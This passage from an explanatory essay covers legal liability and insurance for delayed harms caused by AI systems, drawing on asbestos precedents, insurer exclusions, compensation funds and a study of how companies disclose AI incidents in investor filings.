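Under market-share liability, the maker of the most accurate model pays the most. Dividing damages in proportion to each model's wrongful rejections is fairer and gives each company a reason to reduce its errors, but it requires an audit of every model as it was when it made those decisions. A court could start with market share and reduce a company's payment if the company produces logs that prove a lower error rate, which would also give companies a reason to keep logs.

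Workers with asbestos-related cancer had often breathed in dust at several workplaces, and medicine could not show which exposure had caused the disease. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords let workers sue any employer that had wrongly exposed them and so materially increased the risk. Applying the same rule to AI would be a much larger step, because every employer in *Fairchild* had wrongly exposed workers to the same danger, whereas someone who used three chatbots may have received good advice from two of them.

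### Which insurance policy pays

A claimant who wins a case against a company that has closed or can't pay may receive nothing unless the company's insurance covers the claim. Whether it does depends on the type of policy.

An occurrence policy covers harm that happened during the policy period, even if the claim comes much later. In the ventilation example, a policy covering 2030 could pay for the lung cancer in 2042. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy period, so the company would need a policy in force when the owner claims, and that policy would have to cover events as far back as 2030. If the company closed in 2035, the owner would be protected only if somebody had paid for extended cover.

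Asbestos can cause cancer decades after exposure, and insurers learned from it how expensive occurrence policies can be. They faced huge bills in the 1980s on policies from the 1950s and 1960s, which contributed to a shift towards claims-made cover for many risks. Johns-Manville, a large American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its liabilities has at times paid only about 5% of a claim's value.

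Some insurers are now excluding AI-related claims. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policies that would rule out claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Verisk's exclusions would not affect claims over most older risk scores, because those systems don't generate content.

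An exclusion added today normally leaves earlier occurrence policies unchanged, but in claims-made insurance it can remove cover for undiscovered harm that a system did years ago. A developer can buy separate AI insurance, but insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and slow harms are the least likely to appear in that data.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance would protect claimants from companies that have no cover. When Germany's parliament passed the new law, it made a non-binding request that the government consider requiring insurance for the EU representatives of non-EU manufacturers, because these representatives can be liable. It also asked the government to look at a privately financed compensation fund. The consumer federation had suggested creating a fund if experience shows a need for it, like the one that protects German package-holiday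 customers when a travel company fails.

The Directive allows member states to set up schemes for victims who can't get compensation because the liable companies are insolvent or have disappeared. It recommends that they avoid using public money. Britain already has a similar scheme for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Since 2014, a levy on insurers has paid for compensation to workers who can't trace a former employer or its insurer.

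A fund could help most when a harm is discovered after the developer has closed, but financing it with a flat levy would make careful developers pay for careless ones. Premiums for compulsory insurance can reflect each developer's risk, but insurers could keep a small company off the market by refusing to cover it. They may also charge high prices while they have little data. A reasonable compromise would be to require insurance for systems that can seriously injure people and use a small levy for cases where no insurer is left to pay. Neither would help a rejected job applicant unless the law also covered financial loss and discrimination.

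### Whether companies disclose the harm themselves

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must file reports telling investors about risks that could matter to them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings reflect the harm that companies' AI systems do. They matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings that the companies involved made before and after each one, and checked whether the filings mentioned the same type of risk.

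For half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. In 44.5% of cases it mentioned the risk both times, and in 5.2% only afterwards. Companies reported the incident itself in 1.7% of cases. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

The researchers suggest that companies add a risk to their disclosures after an incident only where someone can hold them to account. Among incidents whose type of risk the company had not already mentioned, none of the 127 involving disinformation, surveillance or damage to the information ecosystem led the company to add it in its next filing. That fits the suggestion, since these harms rarely give one person a claim. But only one of the 82 incidents involving discrimination led to such an addition, even though victims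 of discrimination can sue. Short deadlines and hidden decisions may partly explain this, since a right to sue costs a company little if few people discover the harm in time. The study can't test that explanation because it did not measure lawsuits or costs.

Disclosure has also improved for reasons that may have little to do with individual claims. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies began to mention many AI risks at once after ChatGPT's release. Language models did most of the classification, though their results agreed well with a human coder's in tests. The sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, and incident databases miss unreported harms.

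A company's general warning to investors does little to help someone sue in time. If the company tells them its AI "may" discriminate, a rejected applicant still doesn't know whether the company used AI on her application or whether the result was wrong. The company might argue that the warning means she should have known of the harm, which would start the time limit under a discovery rule. Courts should be slow to accept this, because the warning contains none of the facts she would need to sue.
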